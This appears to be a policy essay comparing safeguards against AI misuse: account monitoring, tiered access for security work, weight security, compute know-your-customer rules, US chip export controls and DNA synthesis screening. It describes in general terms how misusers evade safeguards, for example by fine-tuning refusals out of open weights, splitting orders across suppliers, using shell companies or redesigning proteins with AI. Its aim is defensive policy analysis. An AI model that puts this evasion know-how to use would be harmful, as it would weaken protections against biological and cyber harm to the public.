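A classifier has to decide quickly, based on the current exchange. Monitoring can cover an account's behaviour over weeks, and people can review what the automated systems flag. It suits long campaigns such as the dating-app fraud, where the criminal group may need the model every day for a month and a delay in detection is tolerable. It does much less about a person who needs one answer, because the user has that answer by the time a reviewer reads the conversation. The delay may not be tolerable if the answer is a missing step in making a pathogen.

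Developers can restrict what a suspicious account can do instead of banning it. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This limits the harm to users who are wrongly flagged, since they keep the ordinary service.

Honest users lose some privacy to monitoring, because the developer has to keep their data long enough to examine it. Monitoring also requires cooperation from any company through which users reach the model. For example, Anthropic's vetting programme for security work is mostly closed to customers who reach Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety flags. When one developer bans a user, other developers need to act on the same information, or operators like the one behind the virologists' platform can continue with another developer's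 model.

### Tiered access

The measures above don't distinguish between a penetration tester and a burglar who type the same request. With tiered access, developers separate the two by requiring proof of identity and purpose before granting access.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model to write an exploit, of whom 990 are professionals with permission to test the system and 10 are criminals. Blocking everyone reduces legitimate use and misuse equally, so the targetedness ratio is 1. If vetting instead clears 900 of the professionals and one criminal with a convincing false identity, the developer blocks 90% of the criminals and about 9% of the professionals, and the ratio rises to about 10. But the criminal who passed vetting gets far more help than the default would have given.

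Anthropic runs the most detailed public example. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on 6 October, replaced a single level of access with three. The starting point for everyone else is restrictive: the company describes the safeguards on its generally available models as conservative and as blocking most cyber work. Any user can still review code, patch known flaws, look for vulnerabilities in their own source code and sort through security alerts. The rest requires an application, on terms that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

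| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, development of exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals, including open-source maintainers and bug hunters | Organisations whose testers mainly do offensive work | Organisations with authority to test such systems |
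| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Higher tiers require more proof. An individual seeking Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must document the company's security programme, name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It must also show certificates, published work or a past test report. An established testing firm can rely on a recognised accreditation, while a small firm without accreditation needs at least two certified testers and a year-old business registration. Organisations seeking either of the two upper tiers must also attest that they run background checks and control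 the devices their testers use.

Some of the rules address ways that earlier checks failed. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access will exclude long-lived API keys, and until then keys must expire within seven days. Under that limit, the intruders who used a stolen key for about three weeks could have used it for one week at most. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems, so a security firm needs separate permission to serve clients. Under the managed-service option, those clients never prompt the model or see its raw output, which makes reselling access a clear breach. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

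Tiered access works against criminals who cannot pass as a credible organisation. It is weaker against a dishonest employee of an approved firm, or a government that can pressure such a firm. Anthropic says it considers the risk that someone could force an applicant to hand over access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's earlier programme for firms that secure critical software, move into the Specialized tier.

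The scheme disadvantages individuals most, since an independent researcher who writes exploits for a living cannot get Red Team Access, however good their work is. It also depends on outside organizations, including the bodies that certify testers and the cloud companies through which many customers buy Claude. It covers only cybersecurity, so an approved security team faces the same biology safeguards as anyone else.

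OpenAI introduced its equivalent in August 2026 in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*. It has two tiers: Daybreak Blue, which is open to organisations and to adults applying as individuals, and Daybreak Red, which is for organisations, with rare exceptions. The main difference from Anthropic's scheme is that Anthropic offers its strongest models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, in every tier and varies the tasks they will perform, whereas OpenAI varies the models as well. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. The specialised GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval on top of Red. Reduced refusals are off by default, so an approved user must switch them on for a request.

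Anthropic's design gives a lone maintainer of important software better help, but it relies on classifiers to keep verified users to defensive work. OpenAI's design relies less on classifiers but leaves small defenders with weaker tools. Which is safer probably depends on how much a model would help an attacker who passes the easiest check. If it would help a great deal, withholding the model from the lower tier is worth leaving small defenders with weaker tools.

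### Guarding and releasing the weights

A thief who copies the weights escapes the classifiers, bans and tiers, just as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. Weight security is meant to stop insiders and the most capable attackers, such as foreign intelligence services. When tests showed what Astra could do, OpenAI strengthened encryption and other protections for weights, moved testing into isolated environments with restricted network access, and paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new rules. Ordinary users hardly notice such measures, but they slow down and inconvenience the developer's researchers. Any cloud company that stores or runs the model has to meet the same standard, or thieves will target that company instead.

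Measures for model developers should also include controls on their own use of their models. OpenAI believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI had adequate safeguards for customers' use of its models but did not apply them to its own use.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up the same controls by choice. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Before publishing, a developer should test the model with its refusals trained away, as a determined user would have it, and compare the result with what people can already download. If the model adds little to existing open ones, publishing it does little further harm, and withholding it would deprive hospitals and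 researchers of real benefits. If it adds a lot, the developer can host it first and reconsider publishing later. Hosting may delay the added harm by only months, because open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 have stayed close behind the most capable models.

### Matching measures to capabilities and users

Before assigning measures, a developer can ask how bad the worst plausible use would be and how much it knows about the user. The table gives a reasonable starting point for a hosted model whose abilities the developer has tested.

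| What the model adds for an attacker | Unverified user | Verified individual | Vetted organisation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little beyond free tools | Refusals; monitoring for large-scale abuse | Same | Same | Publishing is reasonable |
| Serious help with harms that victims can mostly recover from, such as data theft | Classifiers with a wide margin; bans | Defensive tasks | Offensive testing with proof of authority, named users and retained records | Hold back while the model is well ahead of open ones |
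| Serious help towards mass death, such as work on a pandemic pathogen | Filtered training data where practical; block | Block | Narrow access for named staff on a reviewed project | Do not publish; protect against theft by states |

An account with a suspicious history should drop to the first column regardless of what its owner has proved. The limits in the bottom row are strict enough to seriously hinder honest biologists, because a mistake there may be irreversible. Those in the middle row can allow some misuse because targets have their own defences. A developer unsure which row a model belongs in should start with the lower row, since it can loosen a hosted model's limits in an afternoon.

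## Choosing measures for chip sellers and cloud providers

A developer can change the limits on a hosted model at any time, but a chip seller has control only until the sale. Afterwards the buyer can move the chips, resell them or pool them with others, and the seller cannot take them back. A compute provider, by contrast, can cut a customer off after the deal. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argue on these grounds that rules on rented compute can be more precise than rules on chip sales.

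### What a compute provider can see

A compute provider has billing records and also knows how a customer's chips are wired together, because customers specify this when they order. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a provider could probably use such records to work out how much computation a job has consumed and what broad type of job it is. For instance, training a large model tends to need a different arrangement of chips from running a finished one for the public.

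Cloud providers cannot see most of the content of their customers' work. Heim and colleagues find that, without direct access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell what data the customer is training on or whether the customer has run a particular safety test. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see what a customer is processing. With more research, the same technology might let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as that a test took place, without revealing the rest.

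A provider can notice when a small customer suddenly grows very large, or when a company that ordered chips to run a chatbot appears to be training a new model. But it cannot distinguish a chatbot that helps with homework from one that writes ransomware, because both could be the same open-weight model running on eight rented chips.

### A know-your-customer scheme for large users

Egan and Heim designed their scheme around what providers can see. They borrowed its structure from the rules for banks. It has five parts:

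1. **Threshold.** The government sets an amount of computation above which the checks apply, counted as the total number of operations a customer's project uses over time.
2. **Identity check.** The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, directors and beneficial owners, and compares them with government registries. A beneficial owner is a person who controls the company or holds at least 25% of it. The customer also states what the compute is for and whether it will sublet any.
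3. **Record keeping.** The provider records each grant or refusal of compute above the threshold, and watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.
4. **Reporting.** The provider tells the government about customers that match a high-risk profile. Warning signs include a place on the US Entity List, unclear funding, and a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.
5. **Refusal.** The provider denies service to customers the rules exclude, and the government can order it to pause or end service to a customer that breaks them.

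Egan and Heim suggest starting the threshold at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that amount at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A customer renting 4,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each able to perform about 989 trillion operations a second, would cross the threshold after about 58 days if the provider counted the chips as running at full speed. Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which would fall on days 29 and 47. If the customer had not completed the checks by day 58, the provider would cut it off. In practice the provider should know much earlier, since an order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team.

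A fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Egan and Heim expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which means growing eight to 64 times over three years. A threshold still at GPT-4's level would by now cover many projects far from the frontier. But if the threshold were raised, capable models could fall below it, because more efficient training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute. The scheme therefore depends on regular reviews and on dangerous abilities continuing to need a lot of compute.

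Egan and Heim wrote that US cloud providers were not required to verify customers before giving them access to advanced AI compute. Three years later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the government to require it.

### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published on 8 December 2026, covers model testing, incident response and KYC. Its KYC proposal extends Egan and Heim's idea in two directions.

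The first is to check more kinds of customer. Microsoft would have providers identify anyone who obtains frontier-scale compute or elevated access to high-risk model capabilities. That would put a developer's vetting programme, such as Anthropic's for security work, under the same kind of duty as a cloud company's checks. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) reports that the checks would also cover intermediaries. These would presumably include resellers of the kind the dating-app studio used.

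Microsoft also wants the checks to continue after a customer gains access. Providers would look for signs that someone has taken over an account, is evading the rules or is engaged in serious misuse. Such monitoring might have caught the ShinyHunters affiliates and their stolen keys.

Microsoft asks governments to agree on a common minimum for these checks, so that customers can't choose the country with the most lenient rules. Smith has also presented KYC as added protection for open-weight models, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). The argument is reasonable when someone needs rented chips to train such a model further or run it for many users, but the checks wouldn't cover a person who runs one copy on their own machine.

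The company has a commercial interest in the outcome. It rents out compute, and a large firm can handle new paperwork more easily than a small rival. It also says it already runs checks in proportion to risk on Foundry, its platform for building with AI models, so a legal duty might change its practice less than its competitors'.

### The US remote-access rule

While Microsoft's plan is a proposal, one control on rented compute is already law. For years the United States restricted shipping advanced chips to China but not renting them to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley gives this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*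 (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country.

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It controls the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports advanced chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS decides each application case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

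"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The unit combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

*TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × number of bits in each operand*

Chips can usually work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the number of bits puts different formats on the same scale. The calculation uses the format that gives the highest result. It leaves out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros, which roughly doubles the figures in much of Nvidia's marketing. Nvidia's published specifications give these results for two of its data-centre chips:

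| Chip | Peak rate (trillions per second) | Bits | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM version) | 989.5 | 16 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 8 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3, so 334 |

These chips commonly come in servers of eight, so the threshold corresponds to about 95 servers of H100s or 42 of B200s.

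Suppose a Norwegian operator buys 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company whose parent is in Shanghai. The 1,000 chips come to 15.8 million TPP, so the sale needs a licence. If the operator plans to rent out only 700, the total is 11.1 million and this part of the rule doesn't apply. If the tenant later asks for 800, the total rises to 12.7 million, and the operator itself must get a licence for the change of use, even though the chips haven't left Norway.

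Splitting the order between two buildings does not necessarily keep it below the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the threshold covers "linked data centres", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one unit. Two linked halls with 400 H100s each for the same Shanghai company would together provide 12.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster expects that operators will need to examine how their sites connect, and encourages them to comment on the threshold and the method of adding sites together before comments close in January 2027. Building the chips into a foreign-made server makes no difference either.

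Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes having a "reason to know", as JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* notes, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking about an obvious warning sign. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership. A legal alert on Mondaq describes exporters' existing duty to find out where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS has also made customer checks a condition of some licences for chip exports to China, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

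Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. After that, they may face restrictions on future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, although companies with US headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are made.

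The rule's threshold is set in TPP, which measures how fast a set of chips can work, whereas Egan and Heim's counts the total work done. The Shanghai company with 700 H100s would stay under the US threshold, but in a year at full speed its chips could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to cross a threshold at GPT-4's level. Chip sellers can apply a limit on speed more easily because they can calculate the speed before delivery. A limit on total use catches customers who run fewer chips for longer, but only the firm that runs the data centre can keep the count.

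### Which misusers the measures would reach

The remote-access rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS worries that foreign governments and militaries could use advanced AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyber-espionage. Some of that would be misuse, but by states with large budgets rather than criminals, whom the rule was not designed to stop.

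The two smaller groups need far less compute than that. A server with eight H100s, enough to run many large open-weight models, has a TPP of 126,656, or about 1% of the threshold. Even if a criminal group rented a hundred times as much, the rule would apply only if the customer or its parent was headquartered in one of the listed countries.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that their full scheme would also miss dangerous models that need little compute. They would not lower the threshold to catch such models, because providers would then collect more information than they could use and place a heavy burden on ordinary customers. This limitation almost rules out compute measures against the group trying to make a pathogen, whose computer work might fit on a laptop it already owns. A package against amateur biological attacks should therefore rely on compute measures hardly at all and focus on DNA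 suppliers and model developers.

The criminal group is a little more exposed because it rents ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Egan and Heim suggest a tiered system in which every customer of rented infrastructure passes a light identity check and only the largest customers undergo a full one. They trace the idea to a 2021 anti-hacking order in which President Trump told the Commerce Department to make providers verify who opens accounts. A light check might have helped investigators identify the ShinyHunters affiliate who rented ten Amazon servers, but only if the affiliate had used a real identity.

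Limits on large-scale compute could still affect both groups indirectly, because the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies that need many chips. If those companies train new models more slowly, the strongest uncontrolled models will also improve more slowly.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives some indication of how large this effect might be. It reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A developer's newest model is on average three months old if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one a year, so by this simple measure the public would gain about three months on Moonshot's models.

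That forecast comes from a company with a stake in the rule, assumes a complete loss of access, and was made before anyone could observe the rule's effects. The rule still allows rentals below the threshold and licensed rentals above it. Other open-weight developers may release models in the meantime, and a company short of chips can move some from serving users to training. The public would also gain nothing if the delayed model were no weaker than the one it replaced on the schedule. Three months is best treated as a generous guess for one developer, and a package designer should check what other models criminals could use before counting the delay as protection against them.

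### Smuggling and hidden owners

A customer that can't rent chips legally may try to get them by other means. Members of both parties in Congress have criticized Nvidia over reports that its restricted chips are reaching China (The News International). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

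Huang accepts that smuggling is happening, but we can't tell from this how many chips are involved, so it is weak evidence of how far sales controls have failed. But even a small smuggling route could matter. Smuggling 42 servers of B200s into China gives the buyer computing power equivalent to the rule's whole threshold. The buyer keeps that power for the life of the chips, and no cloud provider can switch it off.

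A restricted company can hide its ownership from a customer check, without moving any hardware, by setting up a new firm abroad with local directors and having it sign the contract. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks, quotes BIS guidance that a deal through a front or shell company acting for a listed firm would probably break export rules, so the difficulty is detecting such deals. Kharon also describes a May 2023 joint alert in which BIS and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, warned about illicit buyers who hide behind networks of shell companies.

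Two US rules that would help providers screen customers have been delayed or weakened. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a rule that automatically extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they own by half or more. It then suspended the rule, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. Until then, a provider that checks customers' names against the Entity List can clear a listed company's subsidiary. The remote-access rule partly fills this gap for Chinese groups, because it depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Egan and Heim also hoped that providers could rely on a new US requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners. But in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, which makes it harder than they expected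 to find out who owns a US shell company.

A customer can also divide a large project among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. Egan and Heim think this is less attractive for training frontier models than it sounds, because developers want thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them. They still want providers to share information. A technique called private set intersection lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

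Evasion also makes enforcement harder. BIS must judge ownership, links between data centres and later changes of use across many countries, under a rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a specialist who had never seen such a rule come from outside BIS.

### What banks have learned

Banks have run KYC checks for decades, and their experience shows that a legal duty can achieve little until regulators enforce it. US law has required banks to report large cash transactions since the early 1970s. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply across the industry after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

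Customers changed their behaviour too. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people began to split larger sums across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring. Congress eventually made structuring a crime. A published compute threshold would give cloud customers the same incentive to divide a training project among providers.

Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial firms spent $40.7 billion complying with financial-crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, so firms' spending in the United States was nearly 180 times the regulator's budget. The spending estimates cover all work against financial crime, of which customer checks are only part.

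Filing more reports does not necessarily reduce crime. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system. Seizures are an incomplete measure, since anti-money-laundering checks may also deter some criminals, make laundering more expensive, and help investigators trace people afterwards. But a compute scheme that worked about as well as that figure suggests would probably not stop determined criminals on its own.

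Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would be much cheaper because it would cover so few customers. They estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million, so even a $100,000 check on a customer training a similar model would add only 0.2% to the cost. Large cloud companies already have compliance staff, and a company that can spend $50 million has usually given its bank most of the same documents.

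The reply is convincing for the full check on large users, but not for the light check on everyone, which is the one that might inconvenience the criminal group. The light check would involve a vast number of small accounts, many false or stolen identities, and customers for whom even a short delay is a nuisance. Its cost and ease of evasion would be much closer to those of banking checks. A government that wants it should first try it on the services criminals rent most often, and count how many investigations the records help.

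### Privacy and competition

Customers trust cloud companies with trade secrets, medical records and unreleased products. Requiring these companies to monitor their customers could drive them away, and Egan and Heim recall the 2016 dispute in which Apple resisted the FBI's demand to unlock a phone. They propose that providers rely on information they already hold for billing and ask a customer for more only when that information looks unusual. Providers would never need to read customers' code or data.

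Monitoring only the amount of compute customers use protects privacy and works well when the amount is what matters, such as when a government wants to know who is training frontier models. It works less well against small-scale misuse, which only the content of the computation would reveal. Designers should still leave out content inspection, because criminals could respond by using their own machines, and honest customers would give up a great deal of privacy for little protection.

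Critics also worry about competition. Several of the largest compute providers build their own AI models or have close ties to companies that do, so a rule that makes customers explain what they plan to train could give a provider useful information about its rivals. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the wider concern about concentration but expect their proposals to have a limited effect, because the rules would cover only the largest providers and customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They would also apply the same duties to a company's use of its own data centres, so that a developer could not avoid checks by owning its chips. Neither point fully resolves the worry about revealing plans to a rival, because the provider's rivals are the customers who spend that much. Separating the compliance staff who see customers' plans from the provider's own AI teams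 would help more.

Small providers complain that they cannot afford the checks. Microsoft suggests that larger companies share their screening tools with small providers. If only large orders required checks, most small providers wouldn't have to run them anyway, because they don't have enough chips to fill such orders.

Competitors that share information about suspicious customers could appear to be colluding. Egan and Heim cite a 2014 statement by the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They ask for similar guidance on compute.

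The hardest competitive objection is that if only the United States imposes checks, customers who value privacy, and those with something to hide, can rent computing power abroad. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on other governments joining. Egan and Heim would start with diplomacy but note that the United States could withhold chips from countries that refuse. That threat works only while buyers have no good alternative to American chips, and using it too freely would give them a reason to develop one.

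## Choosing measures for DNA suppliers and other firms outside AI

Chip sellers and cloud companies can do almost nothing to stop a small group that wants to make a pathogen, but the group still needs genetic material. A synthetic DNA company can refuse to supply it, regardless of which AI model, if any, the group used.

### Why DNA is a good place to intervene

Most firms that sell laboratory supplies would be poorly placed to prevent misuse. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank IFP, draws on a comparison of synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets, none of which looked as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen uses synthetic DNA, whereas an attacker who can't get a particular laboratory animal can pick a pathogen that doesn't require it. A supplier can also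 learn much more about a customer's purpose from a DNA order than from an order for petri dishes, which reveals almost nothing. And gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so only about 200 companies sell it, most of them in a handful of countries.

Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the guide, so they are not neutral about the value of screening. They do acknowledge that they know of no case in which someone used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon.

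DNA suppliers also don't control every route. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that there are many ways to alter DNA without making it from scratch (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*). Someone who already has a live pathogen can modify it, which IFP considers far easier than building one. IFP rates live pathogens as a comparably important point of control. Pathogen collections, and laboratories that do experiments for paying clients, therefore need their own customer checks.

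### How a supplier screens an order

Synthesis screening starts by checking who the customer is and what the ordered sequence does. Staff look at the buyer's employer and publications, and check whether the buyer is on any sanctions lists. Software compares the order with genetic sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.

Some orders that match a dangerous virus are legitimate, because vaccine researchers order pieces of these viruses too. Suppose a university laboratory orders a gene from a controlled virus. The software flags the order, and the supplier's staff confirm that the laboratory exists, works on that virus and has its institution's approval. They ship the order and keep a record. If a company that was registered last month at a shared office places the same order and cannot explain it, the staff should refuse and tell the authorities.

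Some suppliers skip these checks. A team writing for IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions.

Records of DNA orders are useful even when the orders look harmless. If investigators later find a suspicious pathogen, they can search the records for its sequence and trace the buyer. A would-be attacker who knows this may decide not to order.

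Checking sequences is now cheap. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) notes that several programs are free, including the Common Mechanism and SecureDNA. Checking customers used to be more expensive, but IFP's guide cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. For a typical gene-length order of $70 to $210, the manual check would add 7% to 20% to the price, and the AI-assisted check 0.6% to 1.7%. A supplier could also spread the cost of a check over many orders from the same customer.

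Stewart notes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that false alarms need expensive human review, which adds to the cost of screening. Suppliers also disagree about what should trigger an alarm. No government had published a sufficiently detailed list of dangerous sequences when IFP's guide appeared in June 2026, so each supplier used its own database. Suppliers that screen more strictly could lose honest customers to less strict competitors.

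### Orders divided among suppliers

Each DNA supplier sees only its own orders. If any careful supplier would refuse to make a gene, a buyer could split it into pieces and order them from several companies, and none of the pieces would have to look alarming. Better screening software at each company helps only up to a point, because a very short piece of a dangerous gene can resemble a piece of something harmless.

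DNA suppliers could compare orders through a shared clearing house, which would check whether pieces ordered from different companies fit together into something dangerous and alert the suppliers before they ship. Suppliers resist pooling raw orders because a drug company's sequences can be trade secrets, so the comparison has to hide each customer's designs from the other suppliers. IFP describes early work on such a clearing house and considers coordination as much of a problem as the technology.

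Coordination is harder for short pieces of DNA because up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA. Until a clearing house covers most of those companies, a designer should assume that screening protects much less against a patient buyer with some skill than against an amateur who orders a whole gene.

### Proteins that AI has redesigned

Screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats. AI design tools can weaken this method by proposing proteins that have unfamiliar sequences but may still do the same job as a known threat.

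In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere tested how well DNA screening programs detect proteins of concern that have been redesigned with AI. They used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 redesigned versions of 72 such proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. Detection rates varied widely, and one program missed more than three-quarters of the redesigned versions. The researchers shared the results confidentially with the programs' makers, who developed fixes. Afterwards the programs caught, on average, about 97% of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work like the original proteins.

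The study was done entirely on computers, so nobody learned whether the roughly 3% that still got through would have been harmful. IFP cites later laboratory tests in which a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep their function. It concludes that suppliers who don't screen at all are the more urgent problem, since an attacker who finds one doesn't need to disguise anything. That seems right for now, but the 97% applies only to the design tools and screening programs in that study, and the makers of screening programs will have to repeat the exercise as design tools improve.

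As an AI developer, Google DeepMind has tried to help suppliers. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes its SynthID Bio, a proof of concept that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A supplier that found the mark would know that a design came from an AI tool, but not finding one would mean little, because an attacker could use a tool that doesn't add it.

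### How many suppliers have to screen

IFP argues that screening by four in five DNA suppliers is still useful even if the fifth ships without checking. To show why, it built a model with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. The model follows an attacker who may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or try again after a refusal.

A simplified version shows how the parts interact. Let *c* be the share of suppliers that screen and *e* the share of dangerous orders that screening catches. An attacker who picks a supplier at random succeeds on any one order with probability *p* = 1 − *c* × *e*. After each refusal, let *s* be the chance that the attacker gives up or the police step in. The chance that the attacker eventually succeeds is then:

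*P* = *p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *s*)

With *e* at 90% and *s* at 50%, both invented for illustration, the results are:

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that one order succeeds | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 90% |
| 50% | 55% | 71% |
| 80% | 28% | 44% |
| 100% | 10% | 18% |

Raising screening coverage from 20% to 50% of suppliers lowers the attacker's chances by 19 percentage points, and raising it from 50% to 80% lowers them by another 27. The pattern is similar in the full model, where patchy screening achieves almost nothing and the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50% or 60%. IFP's target is more than 80% of suppliers.

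The result depends heavily on *s*. If a refusal has no consequences, *s* is zero and a persistent attacker always succeeds eventually, even at 80% coverage. Much of the protection therefore comes from reporting refused orders to the police.

It also depends on the attacker not knowing which suppliers screen. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker that let police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced LoJack, even though fewer than 2% of cars had it, because thieves could not tell which ones did. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a car thief steals many cars and will sooner or later take one with a tracker, whereas someone planning a pandemic may need to succeed only once.

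Coverage today is probably far below the target. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify a screening process at only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide. Some of the others may screen without advertising it.

Any one government can do only so much about this because suppliers are spread across countries. By IFP's count, 33% of gene-length suppliers are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Perfect compliance in the United States and the EU would cover 36% of suppliers, a level at which the modeled benefit is small. Adding China would bring the total to 69%. Reaching 80% would still require some suppliers in other countries to screen, either voluntarily or because they want American customers.

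### The law in the United States and Europe

Screening of DNA orders was voluntary for most of its history. The US government's first guidance, in 2010, was not binding, and a 2024 framework tied federal research funding to screening but let suppliers certify their own compliance.

The White House replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the new rules, which come fully into force in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

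- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers and report orders whose purpose it cannot resolve;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will also maintain the list of dangerous sequences and send test orders to check whether suppliers catch them. This addresses two of the older system's main weaknesses, the lack of a common standard and the reliance on suppliers' own assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

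The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines may run only jobs that a verified screening program has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. According to 王, Gronvall notes that this leaves out the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins.

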